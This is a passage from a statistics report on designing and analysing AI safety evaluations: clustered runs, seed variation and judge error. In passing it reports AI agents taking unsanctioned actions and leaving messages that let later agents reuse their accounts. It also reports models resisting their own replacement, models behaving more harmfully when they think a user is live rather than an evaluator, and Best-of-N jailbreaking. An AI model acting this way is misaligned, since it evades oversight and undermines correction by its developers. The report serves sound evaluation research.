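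Real correlations can be much higher. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found correlations from 0.59 to 0.95, with a median of 0.744. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. The median implies a design effect of 4, so a confidence interval that ignores clustering is half as wide as it should be. These results are for coding at a low temperature of 0.3. Safety outcomes at higher temperatures may well be less consistent.

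Different prompts can also form a cluster if an evaluator wrote them from one template or paraphrased one request. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect of 3.4 when 25 prompts share a template. Kaur also reviewed nine public disclosures about frontier models, none of which reported how strongly outcomes within a group were correlated.

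Using Anthropic's models, Miller measured the effect of related questions on three capability benchmarks by comparing the standard error that allows for clustering with the ordinary one. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM asks each maths question in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ratio of standard errors (Miller) | Design effect (ratio squared) |
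|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 |

The 2,500 MGSM questions therefore provide about as much information as 700 independent ones. The correction makes little difference for RACE-H, partly because its clusters have only three or four questions each.

If an evaluation has both repeats and paraphrases, each cluster should contain every run of every paraphrase of the same prompt. Five runs of each of five paraphrases make one cluster of 25 runs. Treating each paraphrase as its own cluster would ignore the agreement between paraphrases.

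### When the ordinary test is too eager or too cautious

In the running example, each prompt has its own 20 scenarios. One prompt may by chance get several scenarios that provoke harm on nearly every run, and the ordinary test cannot distinguish their effect from an effect of the prompt. If the three prompts behave alike and the design effect is 2.2, a test with a nominal false positive rate of 5% would reject independence about 26% of the time.

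If all three prompts had shared the same 20 scenarios, the differences between scenarios would largely cancel out, as in the matched designs above. If each scenario also had the same true rate under every prompt, the variance of the difference between two prompts' observed rates would be 1 − ρ, or 0.7, times the variance used in the ordinary test. The test would then be too conservative, with a false positive rate of about 1.4%.

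The pilot study *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) illustrates this caution. Burnat and Davidson gave OLMo-3-7B-Instruct 20 requests, presenting each one as part of a safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and with neutral wording. They collected 280 responses under each framing. Of these, 10 (3.6%) were harmful under the evaluation framing and 20 (7.1%) under the live one. An ordinary chi-squared test on those counts gives p = 0.06. When Burnat and Davidson compared the framings request by request, they found less harm under the evaluation framing for six requests, more for none, and no difference for 14, with p = 0.024. One request produced 29 of the 48 harmful responses across all three framings, and comparing within requests removes most of its influence.

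Sharing scenarios doesn't always make the ordinary test cautious, because a configuration may raise the rate of harm in some scenarios and lower it in others. Let r be the correlation between a scenario's true rates under two configurations. If the rates vary equally under both, the design effect for the difference is

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρr

This reduces to 1 − ρ when r is 1. When r is 0, sharing scenarios gives no benefit and the design effect is again 2.2. The two errors cancel when r = 1 − 1/m, which is 0.8 for five repeats and 0.95 for twenty. So with many repeats, even slight variation in a configuration's effect makes the ordinary test reject too often.

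All of this assumes that the evaluator wants a conclusion about similar scenarios in general. If she cares only about the scenarios in a shared set, the choice of scenarios adds no uncertainty, and only the randomness of the runs matters. Zhou and colleagues found that an ordinary interval computed from all the pooled runs was about half as wide as it should be for new problems, but about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set. Most safety claims are about more than the scenarios in the test, so the interval for new scenarios is usually the relevant one.

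### Tests that allow for clusters

The simplest remedy is to reduce each scenario to its rate of harm and compare those rates. The running example then has 20 rates per prompt. An analysis of variance compares the spread between the three prompt averages with the spread within each prompt, and gives F = 1.42 with 2 and 57 degrees of freedom, and p = 0.25. The Kruskal-Wallis test, which uses only the ranks, gives p = 0.29. If the configurations shared scenarios, the evaluator would take the difference between two configurations on each scenario and use a paired test. Reducing scenarios to rates loses almost no information when they all have the same number of runs, and it doesn't require an estimate of the correlation.

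Each scenario should be scored by the fraction of its runs that were harmful, not by whether any run was harmful, because the chance of at least one harmful run grows with the number of runs. Otherwise, a configuration with more runs would look more dangerous even if nothing else differed. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) gives an extreme case. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of harmful queries when it gave one response to each, always choosing the most likely next word. With 10,000 random samples per query, 74% of queries had at least one harmful response. The ranking of two models also reversed after about 1,000 samples.

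Corrected chi-squared tests keep the contingency table and adjust for the design effect. Allan Donner's version estimates one correlation for all configurations. When all clusters are the same size, this is the same as dividing X² by the design effect, which gives the p-value of 0.24 above. J. N. K. Rao and Alastair Scott's version estimates a separate design effect for each configuration from how much its results vary across scenarios, then divides that configuration's counts by it. In the running example, the design effects are 1.4 for A, 2.5 for B and 2.3 for C. This turns A's 4 harmful runs out of 100 into 2.8 out of 70, and the ordinary test on the adjusted table gives X² = 3.95 and p = 0.14.

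The lower p-value is mostly due to A's small design effect, which depends on only three scenarios with any harm. Pooling the correlation is probably safer here, unless there is reason to think repeats agree less under A. Both corrections are for designs where each configuration has its own scenarios, and neither accounts for the cancellation that occurs when configurations share them.

Clustered standard errors provide a confidence interval for the difference. For each run, the evaluator subtracts the configuration's overall rate from the outcome (1 for harmful, 0 for not). She adds up these deviations within each cluster to get a total D for the cluster. For a rate based on n runs, the standard error is

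√( ΣD² ) / n

For example, in a scenario with four harmful runs under C, the expected number is 5 × 0.14 = 0.7, so D = 4 − 0.7 = 3.3. D is large when runs in a cluster agree, because their deviations have the same sign. If the runs are unrelated, the deviations tend to cancel, and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. Miller derives the formula by treating the average score as a regression with no explanatory variables.

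For C against A, the clustered standard error is 5.6 percentage points, compared with 4.0 from the ordinary formula. The ordinary formula gives a 95% interval of 2.2 to 17.8 points for C's excess harm. Clustering widens it to about −1 to 21, which includes zero. When configurations share scenarios, Miller applies the clustered formula to the differences in score, which automatically accounts for both the cancellation and any variation in the configuration's effect.

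The cluster bootstrap gives a similar interval by resampling. The evaluator draws 20 scenarios at random from A's 20, with replacement, and keeps all five runs each time she draws a scenario. She does the same for C, calculates the difference between the two rates, and repeats all of this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Drawing individual runs instead would break up the clusters and repeat the original mistake.

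When configurations are tested on the same scenarios, each resampled scenario must keep its runs under every configuration. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a study of harmful tool use by AI agents, resamples behaviours together with their results under all experimental conditions. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests models' defences against social engineering, resamples 20 families of scenarios, keeping each family's variants together and using the same draws for every model. Its intervals describe variation across the families the researchers constructed, and the paper warns against reading them as guarantees about deployment.

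Permutation tests can also shuffle whole clusters. The evaluator shuffles the 60 scenarios among the three prompts, 20 to each, keeping each scenario's five outcomes together, and counts how often the shuffled table is at least as uneven as the real one. This is the card-dealing test from the beginning, with five outcomes on each card. In the running example, roughly a quarter of shuffles are at least as uneven as the real table. The test suits this design because the evaluator originally assigned scenarios to prompts at random.

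For shared scenarios, the equivalent test randomly flips the sign of each scenario's difference between two configurations. A Python library by Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, includes this sign-flip test, which checks every possible pattern of signs for up to 12 items and samples them at random for more. It also has a cluster bootstrap. A user with repeated runs should average them within each scenario before using the sign-flip test, since otherwise it would treat repeats as independent. (Regression with random effects, which gives each scenario its own underlying rate, is another option.)

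### When there are few clusters

Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap are unreliable when there are few clusters. The standard error tends to be too small because it is based on deviations from an average calculated from the same clusters. The usual cutoff of 1.96 also assumes that the standard error is known exactly, but an estimate from a few clusters can be far off.

A basic correction multiplies each configuration's variance by G/(G − 1), where G is its number of clusters, and takes the cutoff from a t-distribution. With 20 scenarios per prompt, this changes little, and the interval for C against A becomes −1.6 to 21.6 points. With only five scenarios per prompt, the cutoff alone would rise from 1.96 to 2.31. A more refined correction, CR2, adjusts for how strongly each cluster pulls the estimate towards itself, and usually comes with its own estimate of the degrees of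 freedom. Another alternative, the wild cluster bootstrap, keeps every cluster but randomly flips the signs of residuals (the gaps between observed and predicted outcomes), with all residuals in a cluster flipped together.

The problem is worse when harm is rare, because clusters without harm provide little information about how much clusters differ. A has 20 scenarios, but its standard error depends mainly on three of them. If A had no harmful runs, both methods would fail in the same way as the simple interval and the ordinary bootstrap.

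Burnat and Davidson ran into this difficulty when they tested whether the training that turns OLMo's base model into an assistant changed the effect of the evaluation framing on harmful responses. Clustered standard errors gave p = 0.025. A cluster bootstrap gave p = 0.18, although 99.5% of its samples had an effect in the same direction. They attribute the gap to standard errors being unreliable when events are rare. The finding is best treated as suggestive, because the test used only 20 requests and the result depends so much on the method.

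Permutation tests remain valid with few clusters, but they can't produce small p-values. If two configurations are each run on three separate scenarios, there are only 20 ways to divide the six scenarios between them, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.1. With four scenarios per configuration, there are 70 ways and the smallest p-value is 0.029. The sign-flip test for shared scenarios, like the exact McNemar test, can't reach 0.05 unless at least six scenarios show a difference. In Burnat and Davidson's comparison of the evaluation and live framings, exactly six requests differed, all in the same direction, so the sign-flip test would give 2/64, or 0.031, instead of their 0.024.

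When no runs are harmful, Kaur recommends calculating the upper bound with a model such as the beta-binomial, in which scenarios' true rates follow a Beta distribution. For 20 scenarios with five clean runs each and a correlation of 0.3, that model gives an upper bound of about 4.8%, compared with 3% for independent runs. The evaluator would have to take the correlation from earlier data, since runs that all have the same outcome contain no information about it. Kaur advises against dividing the 100 clean runs by the design effect of 2.2 and applying the exact binomial bound to the resulting 45, which gives 6.4%, because the design effect corrects a variance and an effective sample size is not a real number of trials.

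### How many repeats are worth running

Repeated runs reduce the noise within scenarios but not the uncertainty from having a limited set of scenarios. With m runs of each scenario, the variance of a configuration's rate is proportional to ρ + (1 − ρ)/m, where ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. As m grows, this approaches ρ, so repetition can never reduce the variance by more than a factor of 1/ρ.

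Miller works through a case in which questions' true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, which gives a correlation of 1/3 between runs of the same question. Running each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third. Four runs cut it by half, six by five ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. For the coding problems studied by Zhou and colleagues, the median limit was a 1.34-fold reduction in variance, so even unlimited runs would narrow the typical confidence interval by only 14%.

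In the running example, five runs of 20 scenarios are worth about 45 independent runs, and unlimited runs of the same 20 would be worth only 67. One run of each of 100 scenarios would be worth 100. But writing and checking a new scenario can cost much more than another run. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of repeats that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

√( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of a scenario/cost of a run )

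If the correlation is 0.3 and a scenario costs ten times as much as a run, the optimal number of repeats per scenario is 4.8, so the evaluator's five would be close to ideal. Estimating the correlation requires at least two repeats per scenario. Repeats are more useful when configurations share scenarios and the effect is similar across those scenarios, because most of the variation between scenarios then cancels out.

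Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a substitute for repeated runs to remove the noise within scenarios, unless the lower temperature is itself of interest. Suppose a model answers true-or-false questions with a single word, and its chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions. At a temperature of 0 it always gives its more likely answer, so each of those chances becomes either 0 or 100%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. With one run per question, the total variance is 1/4 both before and after the change, but after it, repeated runs can no longer reduce that variance.

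Lowering the temperature to 0 can also bias the result. In Miller's second example, the chances of a correct answer range from one third to 100%, and the average score rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to 0. The bias could be much worse for rare harms. A model that chose a harmful one-word answer 10% of the time in every scenario would never choose it at a temperature of 0.

Larsen recommends a temperature of 0 for safety-critical deployments because models' refusals are more stable there. On average, 7.8% of prompts changed label between random seeds at that setting, compared with 19.4% at 1.0. This is compatible with Miller's advice, because developers should test a model at the temperature they deploy it at, and those who deploy at 1.0 should accept the extra noise.

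### Choosing the unit of analysis

None of these corrections helps if the evaluator treats actions from the same run as independent. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions in the July 2026 incident, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one run. The actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, so 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs included unsanctioned actions, compared with 1 of 35 Sol runs. Fisher's test on these run counts gives p = 0.02. Comparing the 17 actions with the 2 as if they were independent would give p = 0.002 and make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

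Even the runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI describes the 19 cases as a few connected behaviours that arose mainly from one agent's sustained activity. Some of the nine Mythos 5 runs may therefore have gone wrong because an earlier one did, and the p-value of 0.02 also overstates the evidence. An evaluator can prevent this dependence by isolating runs, but she can't reliably correct for it afterwards.

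Human testers who adapt as they go create the same problem. Kaur argues that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the previous response, has carried out one trial. A second trial would have to start over with a different operator or random seed and no information from the first.

Kaur also gives an example in which prompts and responses are easy to confuse as units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in 4 cases out of 328 prompts, but the testers had sampled five responses to each prompt. The exact 95% interval for the share of prompts is 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive responses, and the share of harmful responses could be quite different. If a prompt was counted whenever at least one of its responses was flagged, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

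The opposite mistake is to run a single scenario so many times that the table looks large. *Adaptive Capitulation* (Lee, 2026) tested three models on conversations in which a distressed user who feels looked down on asks for help with something that might raise their status. The user asks about a luxury item in one version, a famous partner in another, and weight-loss drugs and cosmetic surgery in the third. Lee ran each version 100 times per model and recorded how often the response supported the request.

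| Request | Claude 4.6 | GPT 5.4 | Grok 4.1 | Chi-squared (Lee) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luxury item | 0 of 100 | 74 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 213 |
| Famous partner | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 98 of 100 | 291 |
| Drugs and surgery | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 300 |

Each test uses 300 responses to a single scenario. The p-values, all below 10⁻⁴⁶, are very strong evidence that the models respond differently to that conversation. They don't measure how the models would differ in another conversation with a vulnerable user, because one scenario gives no information about variation between scenarios. The chi-squared of 300 is the largest possible for 300 responses, and running ten times as many sessions could have raised it to 3,000 without adding a scenario.

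GPT's results depended on the scenario. It supported the request significantly less often than Grok for the luxury item, but the two were almost identical for the other requests. All three conversations also share their first two messages, so they are less varied than three separately written ones would be. Claude scored zero in all three, so it would plausibly also be the most restrictive in similar conversations, but with three scenarios the sign-flip test can't give a p-value below 0.25. Lee could have tested that claim directly with the same 300 sessions per model by running 100 different conversations three times each.

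## Comparing training conditions

When the configurations are training methods, an evaluator can claim either that two particular checkpoints behave differently or that the methods behind them generally produce different behaviour. The claim about checkpoints is enough for a developer choosing which of two finished models to release, but choosing how to train the next model requires the claim about methods.

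Testing more prompts can settle the claim about checkpoints. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models with emergent misalignment, meaning that fine-tuning on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, made them misbehave on unrelated topics too. One was trained on medical data, one on finance data and one on sports data. Each answered 168 prompts on other topics eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time (360 of 1,344), the finance model 34.5% (464) and the sports model 27.3% (367). A chi-squared test gives p = 0.000006. The test treats repeated answers to the same prompt as independent, but testing more prompts would remove any doubt this leaves about whether these three models differ.

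More prompts can't establish that finance data causes more misalignment than medical data. A second model trained on the same finance data might have a rate of 28%, because training is partly random. The random seed usually determines the starting values of any new weights and the order of the training examples, and both affect what the model learns. (The seeds in Larsen's study were different, because they only changed how a finished model sampled its answers.)

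### Variance between and within training runs

Suppose an evaluator trains k models with one method, each from its own seed, and makes n independent evaluation runs on each. The variance of the method's average rate of harm is

σ_b²/k + σ_w²/(k × n)

Here σ_b² is the variance in the true rate across models that the method produces, and σ_w² is the variance of a single evaluation run, roughly p(1 − p) for a rate p. Extra evaluation runs reduce only the σ_w² term, because the σ_b² term is divided only by the number of training runs.

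For example, suppose the average rate is 10% and the true rates of individual models have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

| Training runs | Evaluation runs on each model | Total evaluation runs | Standard error of the method's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 4.2 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 3.1 points |
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 1.6 points |
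| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |

If 1,000 evaluation runs all use one trained model, increasing the number of runs a hundredfold barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the original 1,000 over ten models cuts it by more than half. Each trained model acts as a cluster of runs. The correlation within a cluster is only 0.01 here, but with 1,000 runs per cluster the design effect is 11.

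Using more evaluation runs per model also makes the ordinary test more likely to mislead. Suppose two methods are equivalent, the evaluator trains one model with each, and the true rates are normally distributed across seeds. A chi-squared test on the evaluation runs then gives a significant result about 17% of the time with 100 runs per model, 55% with 1,000 and 95% with 100,000. In most of these cases the two checkpoints really do differ, but it is a mistake to attribute the difference to the methods.

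### Tests on training runs

As with scenarios, the simplest valid analysis compares one rate of harm per trained model, and the number of models limits how small the p-value from a permutation test can be. Even if every rate under one training method exceeds every rate under the other, the two-sided p-value is 2/20 (0.10) with three training runs per method and 2/70 (about 0.03) with four.

*DACE* (2026) shows how much this limit can matter. It compares two safety-training methods, DACE and MAGIC, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three seeds each. On one set of adversarial prompts, the average attack success rates differed by 12.83 percentage points, while the standard deviation between seeds was 1.55 points for MAGIC and 0.70 for DACE. With standard deviations that small, the two methods' rates can't overlap, so the permutation test gives a p-value of 0.10, while a t-test that allows for unequal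 variances gives about 0.001.

The t-test can give a lower p-value because it assumes that rates are normally distributed across seeds, which can't be checked with three models. Here the gap is so large that the assumption hardly matters. On AlpacaEval 2, a measure of general helpfulness, the methods differed by 2.78 points, with standard deviations of 1.12 and 0.68. The permutation test again gives p = 0.10, but the t-test gives about 0.03, and a single unusual seed could have reversed that conclusion. The paper calls this improvement real, which is a little too confident. It also didn't repeat training with different seeds on the two other base models, so the variation between seeds there is unknown.

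An evaluator can sometimes pair training runs, for example by applying both methods to each starting model. Pairing removes the variation that comes from the starting model, but a two-sided sign-flip test needs at least six pairs to produce a p-value below 0.05.

### Resampling seeds and test items together

These tests treat the scenarios as fixed. If every model faces the same scenarios, an unrepresentative set affects all of their rates, and training more models doesn't correct this. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) proposed the multi-bootstrap, which accounts for uncertainty from both the scenarios and the trained models. They distinguished between an "artifact", or one trained model, and the "procedure" that produced it. They trained 25 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in their random seeds.

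To apply the multi-bootstrap, an evaluator draws seeds and test items separately, each at random with replacement, and averages the results of the drawn models on the drawn items. She does this for both methods, using the same items, and records the difference between the two averages. If the methods share starting models, she also uses the same seeds for both. Otherwise, she draws seeds separately for each method. As in the cluster bootstrap, she repeats this many times and takes a confidence interval from the spread of the differences. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the difference has the wrong sign. It is one-sided, so it is about half the size of the corresponding two-sided p-value, which is the kind used elsewhere in this report.

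Sellam and colleagues used the method to study gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. They measured bias as the correlation between a model's tendency to link an occupation with one gender and the actual share of women in that occupation. Accuracy barely changed between seeds (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. A researcher who tested only one model could have found almost no bias or a strong bias, and could not have told from its accuracy that the result depended on the seed.

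They then tried to reduce the bias by training on sentences with swapped pronouns. Training the 25 existing models further on these sentences lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). Training 25 new models on such sentences from the start lowered it to 0.19, but the evidence for this further improvement was weak.

| What the bootstrap resampled | p-value for the further improvement (Sellam and colleagues) |
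|---|---|
| Seeds only | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | 0.053 |
| Seeds and occupations | 0.132 |

Resampling only the occupations or only the seeds makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The p-values also indicate that most of the uncertainty came from having only 60 occupations, so adding occupations would probably have helped more than adding seeds.

Like any bootstrap with few clusters, the multi-bootstrap works less well with few seeds. With three seeds, one draw in nine consists of the same model three times. Few evaluators can afford 25 pretraining runs, but fine-tuning is much cheaper. According to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), earlier work on BERT found that a new fine-tuning seed changed individual predictions more than a new pretraining seed did. That makes it reasonable to repeat only the fine-tuning, although the pretraining seed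 also contributed a lot of variation in the gender-bias study.

### How much harmful behaviour varies between seeds

Studies of emergent misalignment differ widely in how many models they train and offer few direct measurements of seed variation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) covers eight base models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. The paper states that its uncertainty estimates don't capture the full variability across fine-tuning runs. A difference between two of the 104 models could therefore be due to their seeds. Its finding that deception increased consistently across base models is less likely to be due to seeds, because it draws on separate training runs for each base model.

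*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats most experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. Averaging reduces the noise, but readers also need the three separate rates to judge how much remains.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested whether training deliberately misaligned models to give consistent answers reduced their misalignment. The study used five seeds for models of 7 to 20 billion parameters but, because of the compute required, only one for models of 70 billion. Emergent misalignment fell in 74% to 76% of runs with the two most effective methods, so a researcher with a single run would have had about a one-in-four chance of missing the reduction. But these runs also differed in base model, so the seed explains only part of the variation between them.

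Africa and Mani also excluded runs in which the initial training failed to produce misalignment. This makes sense for their question, since those runs had no misalignment to suppress, but it hides some of the variation between seeds. It could also slightly exaggerate suppression, because a model that passed the initial check by luck will tend to show less misalignment when tested again.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) measures seed variation by repeating the fine-tuning with the same data and settings but different seeds. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model trained on the ordinary instructions in the Dolly dataset had a harmfulness score of 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. Every fine-tuned model was still substantially more harmful than its base model, so the finding that fine-tuning weakens safety doesn't depend on the seed. However,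 if models trained on two different datasets had scores that differed by 0.05, the difference might well be due to the seed.

Part of the variance between seeds is evaluation noise (here σ_w²/n), which an evaluator has to subtract, as with the variance between scenarios. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports that two runs of the same configuration had refusal rates 20 percentage points apart. But each rate came from only ten prompts, and two samples from the same model would typically differ by about that much. The gap is a good reason to distrust rates based on ten prompts, but it is almost no evidence of how much training runs differ.

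The variation between seeds also depends on the outcome, so an estimate for one behaviour may not apply to another. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in Greek, accuracy ranged over 7.7 points across three seeds, more than the effect of any intervention tested. The share of responses without a final answer in the requested format ranged from 3% to 41%, but all three models reasoned in Greek every time.

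### One trained model per constitution

In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) fine-tuned models to follow different constitutions, or written sets of principles. Their "Virtuous" constitution encourages autonomy and the pursuit of excellence, while their "Subordinate" one encourages obedience to humans. They conclude that Subordinate models resist human control less but are easier to misuse. They measured misuse by comparing how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

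| Base model | Requests | Virtuous | Subordinate | p (Del Pinal and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 240 | 2.5% | 18.8% | 0.00000002 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 300 | 9.3% | 15.4% | 0.029 |
| Mistral-Large | 300 | 14.0% | 20.7% | 0.031 |

Del Pinal and colleagues calculated p-values with chi-squared tests, switching to Fisher's test for individual categories of request when an expected count was below 5. Fisher's test handles small counts properly, but both tests assume separate sets of requests, and the two models received the same ones. McNemar's test would have suited the data better. The percentages for Qwen imply 26 harmful responses from the Virtuous model and 43 from the Subordinate model, out of about 280 that the judge scored for each. If the Subordinate model complied with every request that the Virtuous model did, the exact McNemar p-value would be about 0.00002. If they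 never complied with the same request, it would be about 0.054. Some overlap is likely because both models' failures are mostly in cybercrime and misinformation, so the published p-value of 0.029 probably understates the evidence that these two checkpoints differ.

The claim about constitutions is less secure. For Qwen and Mistral-Large, each condition is a single LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on top of a fixed base model. If the standard deviation of compliance rates between training runs were one percentage point, the p-value for Qwen would rise from 0.029 to about 0.05, and if it were two points, to about 0.13. The standard deviations for attack success in *DACE* ranged from 0.18 to 1.55 points, so this much variation is plausible.

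Del Pinal and colleagues matched their comparisons more carefully in their tests of AI agents. They ran 240 shared prompts ten times each, treated the prompt as the unit of analysis, and used paired t-tests. The Virtuous Qwen model acted against decisions such as its own replacement in 51.2% of runs, compared with 29.3% for the Subordinate model (p ≈ 10⁻⁴³). This p-value applies only to the two adapters tested and doesn't account for variation between training runs. The size of the gap is stronger evidence that the training conditions differ, because seeds alone would rarely produce it unless the standard deviation between training runs was about 8 points or more. In another test, the Subordinate model authorised a harmful act in 63.0% of runs and the Virtuous model in 8.5%. Seed variation would need a standard deviation of about 20 points to explain this larger gap.

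The same paper includes a comparison where the seed is a more serious rival explanation. Del Pinal and colleagues trained another Qwen model on a minimal constitution, which simply tells the model to be virtuous. It acted against decisions in 43.7% of runs, 7.5 points less often than the model with the full Virtuous constitution (p = 0.0000004). Seeds with a standard deviation of only 2.7 points would produce a gap that large about 5% of the time, so the longer text may have had no effect. (The judge also used an earlier version of its prompt for the minimal model in four of the 30 scenarios.)

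Related adapters provide some support for the HarmBench result for Qwen. Virtuous and Subordinate models trained on half as much data complied with 9.9% and 16.1% of requests, and the minimal Virtuous model with 9.4%. Compliance rates were therefore within a point for models with similar constitutions, and about six points apart between the two constitutions. These adapters aren't full replicates, because the smaller datasets are subsets of the larger ones. The effect also had the same direction in all three base models. Three pairs are too few for a sign-flip test, but consistency across different base models is probably better evidence that the effect generalises than consistency across three seeds of one model.

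The Qwen experiment could have used more seeds. Generating the data, training nine adapters and evaluating them took roughly 80 to 100 hours of GPU time. Using four adapters for each of the two constitutions would have taken about as long, and a permutation test could then have given a p-value as low as 0.03.

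## Errors by the judge that labels the outcomes

The tests so far assume that every label is correct. But in many of the studies above, a judge model assigned the labels, and judges make mistakes. A judge's sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless runs that it does not flag. Here, a run is harmful if careful human labellers would call it harmful under the evaluator's definition.

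If a share θ of runs is harmful, the judge correctly flags a fraction of those runs equal to its sensitivity. It also wrongly flags a fraction of the harmless runs equal to 1 − specificity. The rate that the evaluator observes is therefore, on average,

sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

### Equal errors shrink a difference

Suppose two configurations have true harm rates of 1% and 5%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 under both. The observed rates will be about 5.9% and 9.3%, and only about 15% of the runs flagged under the first configuration will be harmful.

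If the judge has the same error rates in both configurations, its errors multiply the true difference by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (Youden's J). Here J is 0.85, so a difference of 4 percentage points shrinks to 3.4. The risk ratio falls much more, from 5 to 1.6. False flags also add noise. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the evaluator would need about 280 independent runs per configuration with perfect labels and about 950 with this judge.

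However, the judge's errors don't cause false positives if its error rates are the same for both configurations. If the true outcome rates are equal, the observed rates are also equal on average, so the chi-squared test remains valid.

### Unequal errors create a difference

Suppose both configurations have a true rate of 2%, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.90 for both, but its specificity is 0.99 for the first and 0.95 for the second. In 1,000 runs of each, the judge will flag about 28 runs for the first and 67 for the second. The chi-squared test gives X² = 16.8 and p = 0.00004, although the configurations are equally harmful.

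When harm is rare, the judge's specificity matters much more than its sensitivity, because nearly all runs are harmless. Reducing the sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.80 under one configuration would lower that configuration's observed harm rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

A judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still create a false difference between their observed rates. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that both have a true rate of 50%, with a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The observed rates average 46% for the first system and 60% for the second. Those figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.84 on the first system, and 0.90 and 0.70 on the second.

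Configurations often differ in the format, length or tone of their responses, which can all affect a judge. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, in three styles. Human labels for the rewritten responses matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. The counts below follow from the error rates the paper reports for four judges.

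| Judge | Original, flagged of 100 | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 55 | 51 | 48 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma | 30 | 31 | 28 | 17 |
| WildGuard | 55 | 54 | 54 | 47 |
| Llama Guard | 54 | 55 | 56 | 58 |

The HarmBench judge labels the original responses harmful more often than the stories, although the harmful content is the same, and the difference would be significant in an ordinary chi-squared test (p = 0.02). A system prompt that made a model write more like a storyteller could therefore appear to make it safer.

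Apologies may have a similar effect. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested them because models commonly apologise when they refuse, so a judge may associate an apology with safety. Visible reasoning is another likely source of unequal error, since a judge might flag dangerous details that the model considered before refusing. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a report that two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for harm, an error that was rare with other models. (The choice of scoring rule can even reverse a result, as in the scaffold study discussed under regression models.)

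Unequal error can also come from different numbers of attempts. The Best-of-N attack samples many responses to slightly altered versions of a request and keeps the one that a judge rates most harmful. Even if the judge's specificity is 0.99, 100 independent harmless responses have a 63% chance of producing at least one false flag. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N had the highest success rate before correction for false flags and the lowest afterwards. The paper also concludes that judges are barely better than chance on attacked models. This is probably too broad, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged, which left out most of the easy refusals.

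### Human labels from every configuration

The most direct check is to have people label a sample of runs from each configuration, without telling them the configuration or the judge's verdict. The sample must include runs that the judge passed, because any harm it missed will be in those runs.

*Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) checked its judge against 250 human labels from four experimental conditions, with extra samples near the judge's cutoff. The annotator agreed with the judge on 80% of them. Switching to human labels would raise the attack success rate by 7.2 points in the baseline condition, 1.6 in the second and 3.4 in the third, and lower it by 3.4 in the fourth. The gap between the baseline and the fourth condition would therefore change by 10.6 points, which would be enough to overturn many differences between configurations. The paper calls the shifts small,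 however, and reports that they don't reverse any of its main orderings.

A small sample can miss a difference in the judge's error rates between configurations. If people label 100 harmless runs from each configuration in the example above, they will find about 1 false flag under the first and 5 under the second, and Fisher's test on those counts gives p = 0.21. They would need about 280 harmless runs from each configuration to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

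### Correcting the observed rate

The Rogan-Gladen correction, which comes from medical screening, solves the equation for the observed rate p̂ to recover the true one:

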